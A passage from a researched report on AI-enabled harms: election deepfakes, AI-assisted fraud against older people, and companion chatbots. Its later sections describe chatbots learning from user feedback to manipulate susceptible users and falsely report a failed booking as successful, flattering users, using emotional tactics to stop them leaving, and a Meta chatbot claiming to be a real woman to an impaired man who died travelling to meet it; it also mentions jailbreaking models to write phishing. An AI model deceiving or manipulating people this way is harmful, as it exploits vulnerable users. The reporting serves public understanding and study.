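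Their argument is also mainly about national elections, where voters have years of other information. They accept that AI content could have more influence where voters have little else to go on. This is the case in many contests for judge or school board, where a few hundred votes can decide the result and journalists are least likely to notice a fake. The lack of proven cases is therefore much less reassuring about these races than about national ones. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, similarly warn against treating the calm of 2024 as a sign of stability.

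### Harm without a different winner

Deception can do damage even when it doesn't change who wins. A New Hampshire Democrat who stayed home because of a fake phone call lost a vote, regardless of Biden's margin. Deception also harms the candidate it targets. Talarico's campaign had to choose between condemning a fake, which would draw attention to it, and ignoring it, which might let it spread unanswered.

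Some fakes seem intended to humiliate or frighten the person in them. Three weeks before Northern Ireland's 2022 election, a pornographic video that falsely claimed to show the candidate Cara Hunter began circulating on WhatsApp. She believed it was a deepfake, and strangers harassed her in the street. She kept her seat by 14 votes. Other women might still reasonably decide not to stand because of what happened to her, and election results would not show that effect. Simon and Altay think the focus on AI distracts from threats such as intimidation, but in this case AI may have been used to intimidate.

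The harm people mention most often is a loss of trust. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites a March 2026 Marist poll in which 85% of Americans expected AI content to spread misinformation about the midterms. One observer told NPR after the 2024 elections that the "polluting of the information ecosystem" had made people start to give up. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts fear voters will come to doubt genuine footage.

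The evidence here is weaker than the level of concern suggests. A poll about what people expect doesn't measure what happened to them, and the experiments on politicians who falsely cry "deepfake" found little effect on trust in the media. Simon and Altay also point to research showing that people are already too sceptical of true news. If so, constant warnings that nothing can be believed may cause some of the harm, as in the experiment where a general reminder about deepfakes made a genuine confession less convincing.

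## How does AI change fraud against older and isolated people?

AI makes fraud cheaper to run and easier to translate, and lets criminals imitate a relative's voice or a celebrity's face. The schemes are mostly old. Older people lose much more money to them than younger people do, partly because they have more to lose, but it isn't clear that they are easier to fool. It is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from AI, because victims rarely know whether software wrote the messages they received.

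### Losses by age

Victims reported $20.9 billion in losses to the Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). People aged 60 or over reported $7.7 billion of this, a rise of 59%.

| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
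| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,100 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

A small number of very large losses pushes these averages up. In separate reports to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Americans aged 60 or over said they lost about $3 billion to fraud in 2025, five times as much as in 2020. According to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026), 6% of these victims lost $100,000 or more and accounted for 70% of the total. They lost about $310,000 each on average, compared with roughly $8,500 for the other victims. Investment scams, which often began with contact on social media, accounted for $1.06 billion of the losses, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*.

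Many victims never report fraud. The FTC estimates that older Americans lost between about $13 billion and $119.5 billion to it in 2025. The range is wide because nobody knows how often losses go unreported, especially large ones, as Novak (2026) explains in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*.

Losses haven't risen everywhere. In Australia, they fell from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.0 billion in 2024, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre, although AI tools were spreading quickly in those years. People aged 65 or over still reported the largest losses.

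### How much of it involves AI

The FBI classed 22,364 of the 2025 complaints as AI-related. They made up 2% of all complaints and 4% of losses, or $893 million. People aged 60 or over accounted for 3,143 of these complaints and $352 million of the losses. Most of the AI-related losses came from investment scams. "Distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, took only about $5 million.

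These numbers are probably too low, because a widow who has been texting a man from a dating app for months can't tell whether he or a chatbot wrote his messages. The FBI says that many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI may be involved. But some complaints may be wrongly labelled as involving AI, since a victim who put money into a fake "AI trading robot" would naturally mention AI even if the criminals never used it.

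Interviews with people who worked in romance baiting suggest that the undercount is large, at least for that kind of fraud. In romance baiting, a fraudster builds a relationship over weeks or months and then steers the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, mainly trafficking survivors whom gangs had forced to work in compounds in Southeast Asia. From late 2024 onwards, the researchers asked 34 of them about AI, and all 34 reported using ChatGPT every day. The FBI, by contrast, recorded AI in only 2% of losses to romance and related confidence scams.

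But a fraud that uses AI doesn't necessarily depend on it. The workers mostly used ChatGPT to translate, polish their wording and draft replies, and many of their victims might have lost the same money to clumsier messages. Older Americans' losses rose by about $2.9 billion in 2025. Losses labelled as AI-related would account for only an eighth of that rise, even if all of them were new that year.

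### Finding a target

Romance-baiting gangs contact people in bulk through dating profiles or texts that pretend to have reached a wrong number. According to Gressel and colleagues, workers then ask about the person's job, family and investments. They drop people who have little money or stay sceptical, and keep those who seem lonely or eager for company. AI helps most with language here, because a worker who speaks only Chinese can now write fluent Spanish or Arabic. Some gangs have also begun using it to vary their opening messages.

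Advertising brings victims to the fraudster instead. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, in articles that appear in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta projected in late 2024 that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. It estimated that users saw 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud, and that these earned it about $7 billion a year. In May 2025 its safety staff estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States. A British regulator had linked Meta's platforms to 54% of losses from payment scams in 2023.

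Meta banned advertisers only when its software calculated at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud. It charged likely scammers below that threshold more for their ads. According to the same documents, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system selects ads based on users' interests. Someone who responds to one fake investment may therefore see many others, even though nobody decided to target them.

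Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view" of the company's approach. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a corrected figure. He said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025. He also said the higher prices were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in tests they reduced scam reports and slightly reduced Meta's revenue. That is a reasonable defence of the pricing policy, but it doesn't explain a February 2025 document that barred the team vetting advertisers from any action that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue. Stone said this wasn't a hard limit.

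The reporting doesn't show how many of these ads used AI, but individual cases show what a deepfake can add to a scam. In 2024, *The New York Times* reported on Steve Beauchamp, an 82-year-old retiree who saw a video of Elon Musk recommending an investment. Criminals had taken a real interview, replaced Musk's voice with an AI copy and altered his mouth to match. Beauchamp opened an account with $248. Over the next few weeks he put in more than $690,000, emptying his retirement savings, and lost all of it. Fake endorsements are much older than deepfakes, but this one let Beauchamp see and hear Musk apparently vouching for the scheme.

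### The first message

A phishing email is made to look as if it comes from a trustworthy sender so that the recipient will click on a link or hand over information. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters to test AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. Each volunteer received one to three emails. Twelve people (11%) clicked on a link, and 4.5% of the 268 emails sent succeeded. The researchers used nine different emails, four of which drew no clicks, according to Carrier Management (2025).

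The study shows that AI-written phishing can work on older people, but not that it works better than phishing written by people, because nobody in the study received any. The study also had no younger group for comparison. Clicking is only the start of a fraud, and some of those who clicked might have stopped before paying. But the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, so they may have been more careful than usual. One of those who clicked, a retired doctor aged 85, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment.

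An earlier experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), compared AI with human writers, though not on older people specifically. 54% of recipients clicked on links in personalized emails that AI had researched and written. The rate was also 54% for emails by human experts, and 12% for a control group of ordinary phishing emails. AI could therefore let a criminal with no writing skill match the experts' results at very little cost.

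### Building trust

Most of the work in romance baiting is conversation. Gressel and colleagues report that in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and built relationships with them. To test whether AI could do this work, they asked volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two new acquaintances for at least 15 minutes a day each for a week. One was a person with six hours of training in the gangs' methods, and the other was an AI system posing as a person. The volunteers didn't learn about the AI until afterwards. The conversations were friendly, not romantic.

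On the seventh day, the AI and the human partner each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished the study, about ten (46%) did so for the AI and about four (18%) for the human. Participants also reported trusting the AI more, and one called its company "almost addictive". They sent the AI between 70% and 80% of all their messages.

With so few people, the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity tool from the AI and a puzzle game from the human, and some volunteers may have preferred the tool. The human partners were university staff doing this as part of their job, and they lacked a real scammer's months of practice. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings. Still, the study is good evidence that an AI system can keep up a false friendship for a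 week, and keeping up the friendship is the part of the fraud that takes the most labour.

The gangs hadn't fully automated this stage when the interviews ended in 2025. Insiders said forced labour was still cheaper than AI. That may not last, since the price of AI has been falling quickly.

Criminals can also exploit trust between people who already know each other. Reuters reported that someone took over the Facebook account of a Canadian air force recruiter and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme. Mike Lavery, a former army officer who had worked with her, lost C$40,000. He believed he was talking to a friend, and told Reuters that "my guard was down". Reuters did not report any use of AI in his case.

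### The request for money

Cloned voices are most useful to criminals who are asking for money, because the victim has to decide before checking. *The Washington Post* reported in 2023 on the parents of Benjamin Perkin, a 39-year-old Canadian. A man claiming to be a lawyer phoned them and said their son had killed an American diplomat in a car accident and was in jail. He then put a fake Perkin on the line, who said he loved them and needed the money. They collected cash from several banks and sent C$21,000 through a bitcoin terminal before their real son called to chat that evening.

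Perkin had posted videos about snowmobiling online, and the callers may have taken his voice from those. His parents thought the call was odd but still felt that they had spoken to him. It is hard to know how much the cloning mattered, because callers had been cheating frightened parents and grandparents this way for years using only a human voice and a bad phone connection.

Experiments confirm that people often mistake a voice clone for the real speaker. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played 304 people pairs of recordings and asked whether both were of the same person. When one recording was a real voice and the other was its clone, listeners said yes about 80% of the time. They rarely said yes to two real people with similar voices, so they weren't just agreeing to everything. Another 300 people judged whether single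 recordings were real or AI-generated, and recognised 61% of the clones.

| Test | Listeners | AI voices recognised | Real voices recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, 2025 | 300 | 61% | 67% |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 | 1,768 | 71% | 64% |

The newer test, Müller and Choong's *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), used 138 voice systems, including some old ones that are easier to spot. For commercial systems the figure was again 61%. Listeners were almost as good at recognising AI voices as in a similar 2021 test, but they wrongly rejected more real ones. That could become a problem if people start hanging up on relatives who really are in trouble.

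Scam scripts may make AI voices harder to detect. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues had 22 people listen to fake calls about bank fraud, taxes and prizes, half of them in AI voices. The listeners got 37.5% right, which is worse than guessing, though the sample was tiny and the AI voices didn't imitate specific people. Short training sessions don't seem to help. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but not their ability to pick them out.

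None of these tests matches what happened to Perkin's parents. The listeners were judging strangers' voices, and a mother who has heard her son's voice for 39 years might notice flaws that they missed. But the listeners were also calm and had nothing at stake, and most of them knew that some of the voices were fake.

### Paying again

The largest losses usually come from repeated payments. The FBI says victims of cryptocurrency scams see fake profits and put in more money, then have to pay invented taxes and fees when they try to withdraw it. The same criminals or others may later offer to recover the money for a fee. People who reported such recovery scams in 2025 had lost $1.4 billion, although some of them included their original losses. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that the gangs have their most senior people take the money and don't trust AI to do it.

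AI can still help fraudsters overcome a victim's doubts. The BBC reported in January 2025 that Anne, a 53-year-old French interior designer, had lost €830,000 to criminals posing as the actor Brad Pitt. They first asked for €9,000 for customs charges, claiming that Pitt's divorce had frozen his bank accounts. Later they said he needed treatment for kidney cancer, and sent AI-generated pictures of him in a hospital bed. Anne searched for the pictures online, found nothing, and concluded that Pitt had taken them just for her. Before AI, romance fraudsters often used stolen photographs, which such a search could expose.

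When magazines showed the real Pitt with a girlfriend, the criminals sent Anne a news bulletin in which an AI presenter announced Pitt's relationship with a woman called Anne. That reassured her for a while, but she broke off contact in June 2024. A supposed FBI agent then tried to get more money out of her.

### Are older people easier to deceive?

People aged 60 or over made about a quarter of the complaints to the FBI in which the victim gave an age, close to their share of the American population. In the FTC's 2018 data, older adults were the age group least likely to report losing money to fraud, but their median loss was higher, according to Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Says Protecting Older Americans is One of Its "Top Priorities"*. These figures don't establish whether older people are defrauded more often than others, because they may be more or less willing to report it. Some may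 not report a fraud because they fear their children will take over their finances.

The share involving older people varies greatly by type of fraud. The shares below come from the FBI's totals for 2025 and are all slightly too low, because some victims gave no age.

| Type of fraud | Complaints from people aged 60+ | Losses of people aged 60+ |
|---|---|---|
| Tech support | 45% | 49% |
| Romance and confidence | 44% | 63% |
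| Government impersonation | 27% | 52% |
| Investment | 23% | 41% |
| Employment | 12% | 22% |

Older people seem more susceptible to tech-support scams, in which a caller or pop-up warns of a problem with the victim's computer. The FTC (2025) found that people aged 60 or over were five times as likely as younger people to report losing money to such a scam. People in their twenties, however, made the most complaints about sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images.

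In every row of the table, older people account for a larger share of the losses than of the complaints. Wealth is an obvious reason. Novak notes that baby boomers hold about 51% of American wealth and millennials 11%, so most 30-year-olds don't have $300,000 to lose. The same loss may also do more harm to a 75-year-old, who has less time to earn it back.

Older people may be worse at recognising AI-generated voices and images, though the evidence conflicts. Herrmann and Cui (2025), in *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function*, found that people aged 54 to 79 were worse than people aged 22 to 38 at telling Google's AI voices from human ones. Hearing loss was probably not the cause, because the gap remained after the researchers removed the high frequencies that older people tend to miss. Ordinary phone lines also cut out these frequencies. In the second experiment, people who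 were better at hearing emotion in a voice were also better at spotting AI. *When fakes feel real* found that older adults were more inclined than younger ones to see deepfake images as more real than genuine photographs.

Barrington and colleagues found no effect of age, but their listeners were 35 on average, so the study may have included too few older people to detect one. Müller and Choong also found no effect among players of an online game, but their published age comparison stopped at 49. The direct comparison of age groups is better evidence, though it didn't use cloned voices.

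### Isolation and cognitive decline

Poor judgement about fraud can be an early sign of dementia. Patricia Boyle and colleagues at Rush University in Chicago followed 935 older people who didn't have dementia, and reported in 2019 that those who were less wary of scams were more likely to develop it later. Some people may therefore be at greater risk of fraud before they or their families know that anything is wrong. The study didn't involve AI, and many people who fall for scams have no cognitive problems.

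The evidence that isolation matters is weaker. Gangs look for lonely people, which suggests that they find loneliness profitable, and over-60s make up an unusually large share of romance-fraud victims. Think Global Health's *Helping Older Adults Navigate AI Scams* describes older people who go to Facebook or a dating app for company and unknowingly start talking to a criminal's chatbot. But people who use dating apps meet more fraudsters whether or not they are lonely, so this evidence doesn't prove that loneliness makes anyone easier to deceive.

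Isolation also takes away a common defence. In *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025), 37 people aged 70 to 94 discussed AI impersonation in focus groups, and many said they already checked suspicious messages with a relative they trusted. That works only for people who have someone to contact and who become suspicious in time. Romance-baiting gangs make such checks less likely by moving victims to private messaging apps early on. Having family nearby isn't always enough, either. Anne's daughter spent more than a year trying to convince her mother that she wasn't talking to Brad Pitt.

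## How do companion apps and chatbots harm people who depend on them?

Chatbots can harm people who depend on them by endorsing bad decisions and false beliefs, and by making it harder to end a conversation. Experiments have measured both effects over minutes or weeks. It is less clear whether chatbots make people lonelier, because lonely people are also more likely to seek them out. The most serious cases, including several deaths, come from lawsuits and news reports, which can't show how common such harm is.

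### Learning to please

Companies can train a model on the judgements of paid raters and on free signals from customers, such as a thumbs-up or whether they send another message. In 2023 researchers at Chai, a companion app, described using a reward model to pick the replies most likely to keep a user talking. Conversations became up to 70% longer. Longer use is valuable to a business that sells subscriptions or advertising, but neither a user's approval nor the time they spend shows whether a reply did them any good.

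Suppose 1,000 people tell a chatbot that they are tempted to start drinking again. Of these, 980 would approve of a reply that discouraged them, and 20 would approve only of encouragement. Discouraging everyone would get 980 approvals, but a chatbot that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the reply it wants would get all 1,000. Training on approval therefore rewards a model for identifying the 20 people who want encouragement and giving them a harmful reply.

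Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used simulated users to test whether training a chatbot on user feedback teaches it to manipulate people. They started with a small Llama model that already had safety training. Other models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers retrained it on those ratings several times. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about urges to do things such as take drugs or commit violence. Only the 2% of users whose background details suggested they were gullible or over-dependent rewarded it for encouraging these urges. The model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change.

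The obvious remedies worked poorly. In another setting, the chatbot learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded when its booking tool had failed. The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying but began trying to talk people out of their trips instead.

No real person took part, and the researchers decided in advance how the susceptible users would respond. The study is good evidence that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but it can't show that any product on sale does this. A less extreme version did reach the public in an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened its existing protection against sycophancy.

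### Flattery and judgement

Sycophancy is usually milder than encouraging drug use. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all the writers of these posts to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. Reddit users may be harsh judges, but the models also endorsed 47% of a separate set of statements describing harmful or irresponsible acts.

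To find out how this affects people, the researchers had 800 participants talk to a chatbot about a real conflict in their lives. They randomly assigned each person either a flattering version, which endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, or one that did not flatter. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

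Every group used a chatbot, so part of that gap may have come from the other chatbot making people more self-critical. Cheng and colleagues also measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. But participants rated the flattering replies as better, trusted that chatbot more and were keener to use it again, so a company guided by user ratings would move towards the version that gave worse advice. The effect hardly varied with personality or attitudes to AI, which suggests that flattery is a danger to other users as well as vulnerable ones.

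Longer exposure may change how people feel about their friends. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks. By the end of the three-week study, people were nearly as likely to take personal problems to a sycophantic AI as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions. Given a choice, most participants preferred the sycophantic style because it made them feel understood, not because they thought it gave better advice.

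### Trying to say goodbye

Companion apps have a particular opportunity to manipulate a user who is trying to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that between 12% and 23% of conversations in its data included a goodbye. The share rose above half in long conversations.

The researchers then audited six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and say goodbye, 200 times per app. The companion used emotional tactics to try to keep the user from leaving in 59% of farewells on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 27% on Character.AI and 14% on Chai. These five apps averaged 37%. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to promote well-being, never did this.

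To measure the effect on people, the researchers recruited 1,161 American adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. Each participant then said goodbye and received one of six replies at random.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages people sent after saying goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A friendly goodbye | – | 0.2 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 1.0 |
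| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.9 |
| Pressure to answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.5 |
| Hint of something to come | "I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.6 |
| Restraint | The companion grabs the user's arm | 13% | 1.6 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on talking | 3% | not tested |

Every tactic the researchers tested kept people talking. The hint worked best, keeping them for 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds after a friendly goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or, when the replies were pushier, sent angry answers. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra time, but people had met the chatbot only 15 minutes earlier, so they had little reason to feel guilty about leaving. Many were polite, including one who told the chatbot, Jessie, "You take care of yourself too."

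A minute and a half does not show dependence, and the experiment didn't follow anyone over weeks of use. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to leave the app for good, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive. The hint is more worrying because it kept people longest and annoyed very few of them.

The audit also can't show whether companies wrote these replies into their products or the models learned them in training. Flourish's record shows that a company can avoid such replies.

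### What people get from companions

Many people find AI companions comforting. In earlier experiments, De Freitas and others found that talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, mainly because people felt heard. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, Bethanie Maples and colleagues found that 3% said the app had stopped their suicidal thoughts. These are the students' own accounts, and nobody can know what would have happened without Replika, but they are as relevant as the accounts of harm.

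People can find comfort in a companion app and also depend on it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but had more trouble controlling their use. Such people may also suffer when a company changes its product. When Replika removed erotic role-play from its app, some users described something like grief.

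### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

Young people who treat AI as a friend are lonelier than those who don't, according to a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. But 93% had at least one strong friendship in person, so at least 26% of the sample, or nearly four in five companion users, had both a companion and such a friendship.

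The survey can't show which came first. Loneliness may lead people to chatbots, chatbots may take up time that people would have spent with others, or something else, such as depression or a move to a new city, may cause both.

In a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The differences in outcomes between these groups were small and inconsistent. The clearest pattern was that people who used the chatbot most ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so the heavy users may have been heading that way already. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the trial also can't show how they would have felt without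 it.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people either talked to a companion or, for comparison, played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the rest for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person. Some of them asked relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked ChatGPT. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the break ended, but mood and general well-being didn't clearly improve.

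This is better evidence that AI use can cause loneliness, although the effect is small. Participants knew what they had given up and may have guessed what the researchers expected. More people also dropped out of the one-day group. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, and all of them were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which someone in love with a chatbot would probably have refused to do.

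Researchers have had to rely on observation to study people who are more attached. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with others. Following people over time helps establish the order of events, but the same life crisis could have made someone withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot more. Nearly two-thirds of the original users also didn't answer the second survey.

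A few weeks with a chatbot seem to make little difference to the average user's loneliness. Nobody has run a trial on the people most likely to be harmed, those who have confided in one companion for months.

### How many people are at risk

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress or unusual attachment. The numbers in the last column are based on the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

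| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together. They also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. About 5% of American adults seriously consider suicide in a given year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal. But according to these figures, over a million people a week may be telling a chatbot about suicidal plans, so even a low rate of harmful replies would affect many of them.

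In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an Anthropic study, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used an automated system to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a theory that the user was being persecuted. About one in 2,100 could seriously distort the user's value judgements, for instance when Claude called a partner "toxic" after hearing only one side. About one in 6,000 could lead people to act against their own values, such as by sending someone close to them a message that Claude had written.

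These rates are per conversation, so estimating how many people are affected requires an assumption about how the conversations are spread among users. Suppose 100 million people each have ten conversations a week. At one in 1,300, about 770,000 of those billion conversations would have a severe potential to distort beliefs. That would affect 770,000 people if each conversation involved a different person, or 77,000 if the typical affected person had ten of them. The second assumption may be closer to the truth, since someone who believes they are being persecuted is likely to return to the subject.

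The researchers measured the potential for harm, and they usually couldn't see what people did after the conversations. Users rated conversations with this potential more favourably than others, so training a model on user approval can reinforce harmful behaviour. People who acted on Claude's advice often regretted it, but those who had adopted false beliefs tended to remain satisfied.

### Reported delusions

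Some people have come to believe, after long conversations with a chatbot, that it is conscious or has helped them make a world-changing discovery. Journalists often call this "AI psychosis", though it is not a medical diagnosis. *The New York Times* reported in August 2025 on Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness. Over three weeks and about 300 hours, ChatGPT's replies convinced him that he had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He asked more than 50 times whether this was real, and the replies kept reassuring him. He began to doubt it after getting a reply from Google's Gemini that his story was almost certainly false.

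Brooks later sued OpenAI, and others have made similar claims. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

Cause is hard to establish in these cases. Psychosis and mania existed long before chatbots, and mania can itself keep someone up all night talking to one. However, a chatbot could make an episode longer or more severe even if it didn't start it. A friend who heard the same theory every night would eventually object or need to sleep, but a sycophantic chatbot can keep agreeing at any hour, and each agreeable answer becomes part of the text from which it generates the next.

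### A chatbot that claimed to be a real woman

In March 2025 "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot, invited Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey, to visit it in New York. A stroke had left him cognitively impaired, and he had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. According to Reuters, the chatbot flirted with him on Facebook Messenger, repeatedly told him it was a real woman, and gave him an address. His family tried to stop him, but he went. He fell while hurrying to catch a train and died of his injuries three days later.

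The chat opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, but the conversation soon pushed it off the screen. Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it let chatbots tell users they were real people. It said only that the character was not Kendall Jenner, the celebrity who had promoted an earlier version, and did not claim to be her.

Unlike most cases in this area, this one involves a plainly false statement. Meta built a flirtatious character and allowed it to claim to be human, and it made that claim to Wongbandue, who was unusually likely to believe it. No criminal was trying to rob him, as in a romance fraud, and probably nobody at Meta intended him to travel.

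### In court

Lawsuits describe the most serious harms in detail, but they are one side's account. Lawyers choose which messages to quote, and suicide rarely has a single cause.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in Florida. She alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*, and that it had drawn him into a sexual relationship and urged him to "come home" shortly before his death. Character.AI expressed sympathy, pointed to new safety features, and argued that free-speech law protected the chatbot's words. Google said it had played no part in developing the product. In May 2025 a judge let most of the case proceed. Character.AI has since settled, as Stan (2026) notes in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. Google joined the settlement, which was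 reached in January 2026, so no court decided who was responsible.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from telling his mother how he felt, and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that he bypassed its safeguards in violation of its terms of use, and that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and undermine that advice in the next. OpenAI had already acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

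More cases followed on 14 October 2026, when eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards for children (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). The same week, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against the company, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

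Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders in January 2026. The state alleges that the company marketed the app as safe for young users while exposing them to sexual content and material about self-harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). It also alleges that some chatbots resembled characters from children's programmes such as *Bluey*, and that others called themselves psychologists or doctors while advising minors on their mental health. In October the state released a fuller version of its complaint, with conversations from 2025. In one, a chatbot allegedly insulted a user's weight and told them to starve themselves. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) reports that the company has since added safety measures, and that Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour in a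 test. The company had stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations in late 2025.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits against a company but not a state's enforcement action, although Kentucky might struggle to collect any penalty it won. Two days after the filing, a large group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety and users' privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

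In early December the company announced that a firm called Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for the app with a bid of more than $32 million. The bankruptcy court scheduled hearings on the sale for 7 and 8 December. According to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18 but will receive adults' accounts, including their characters and chat histories, so that adults can keep chatting without interruption.

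## How can a chatbot steer what people buy?

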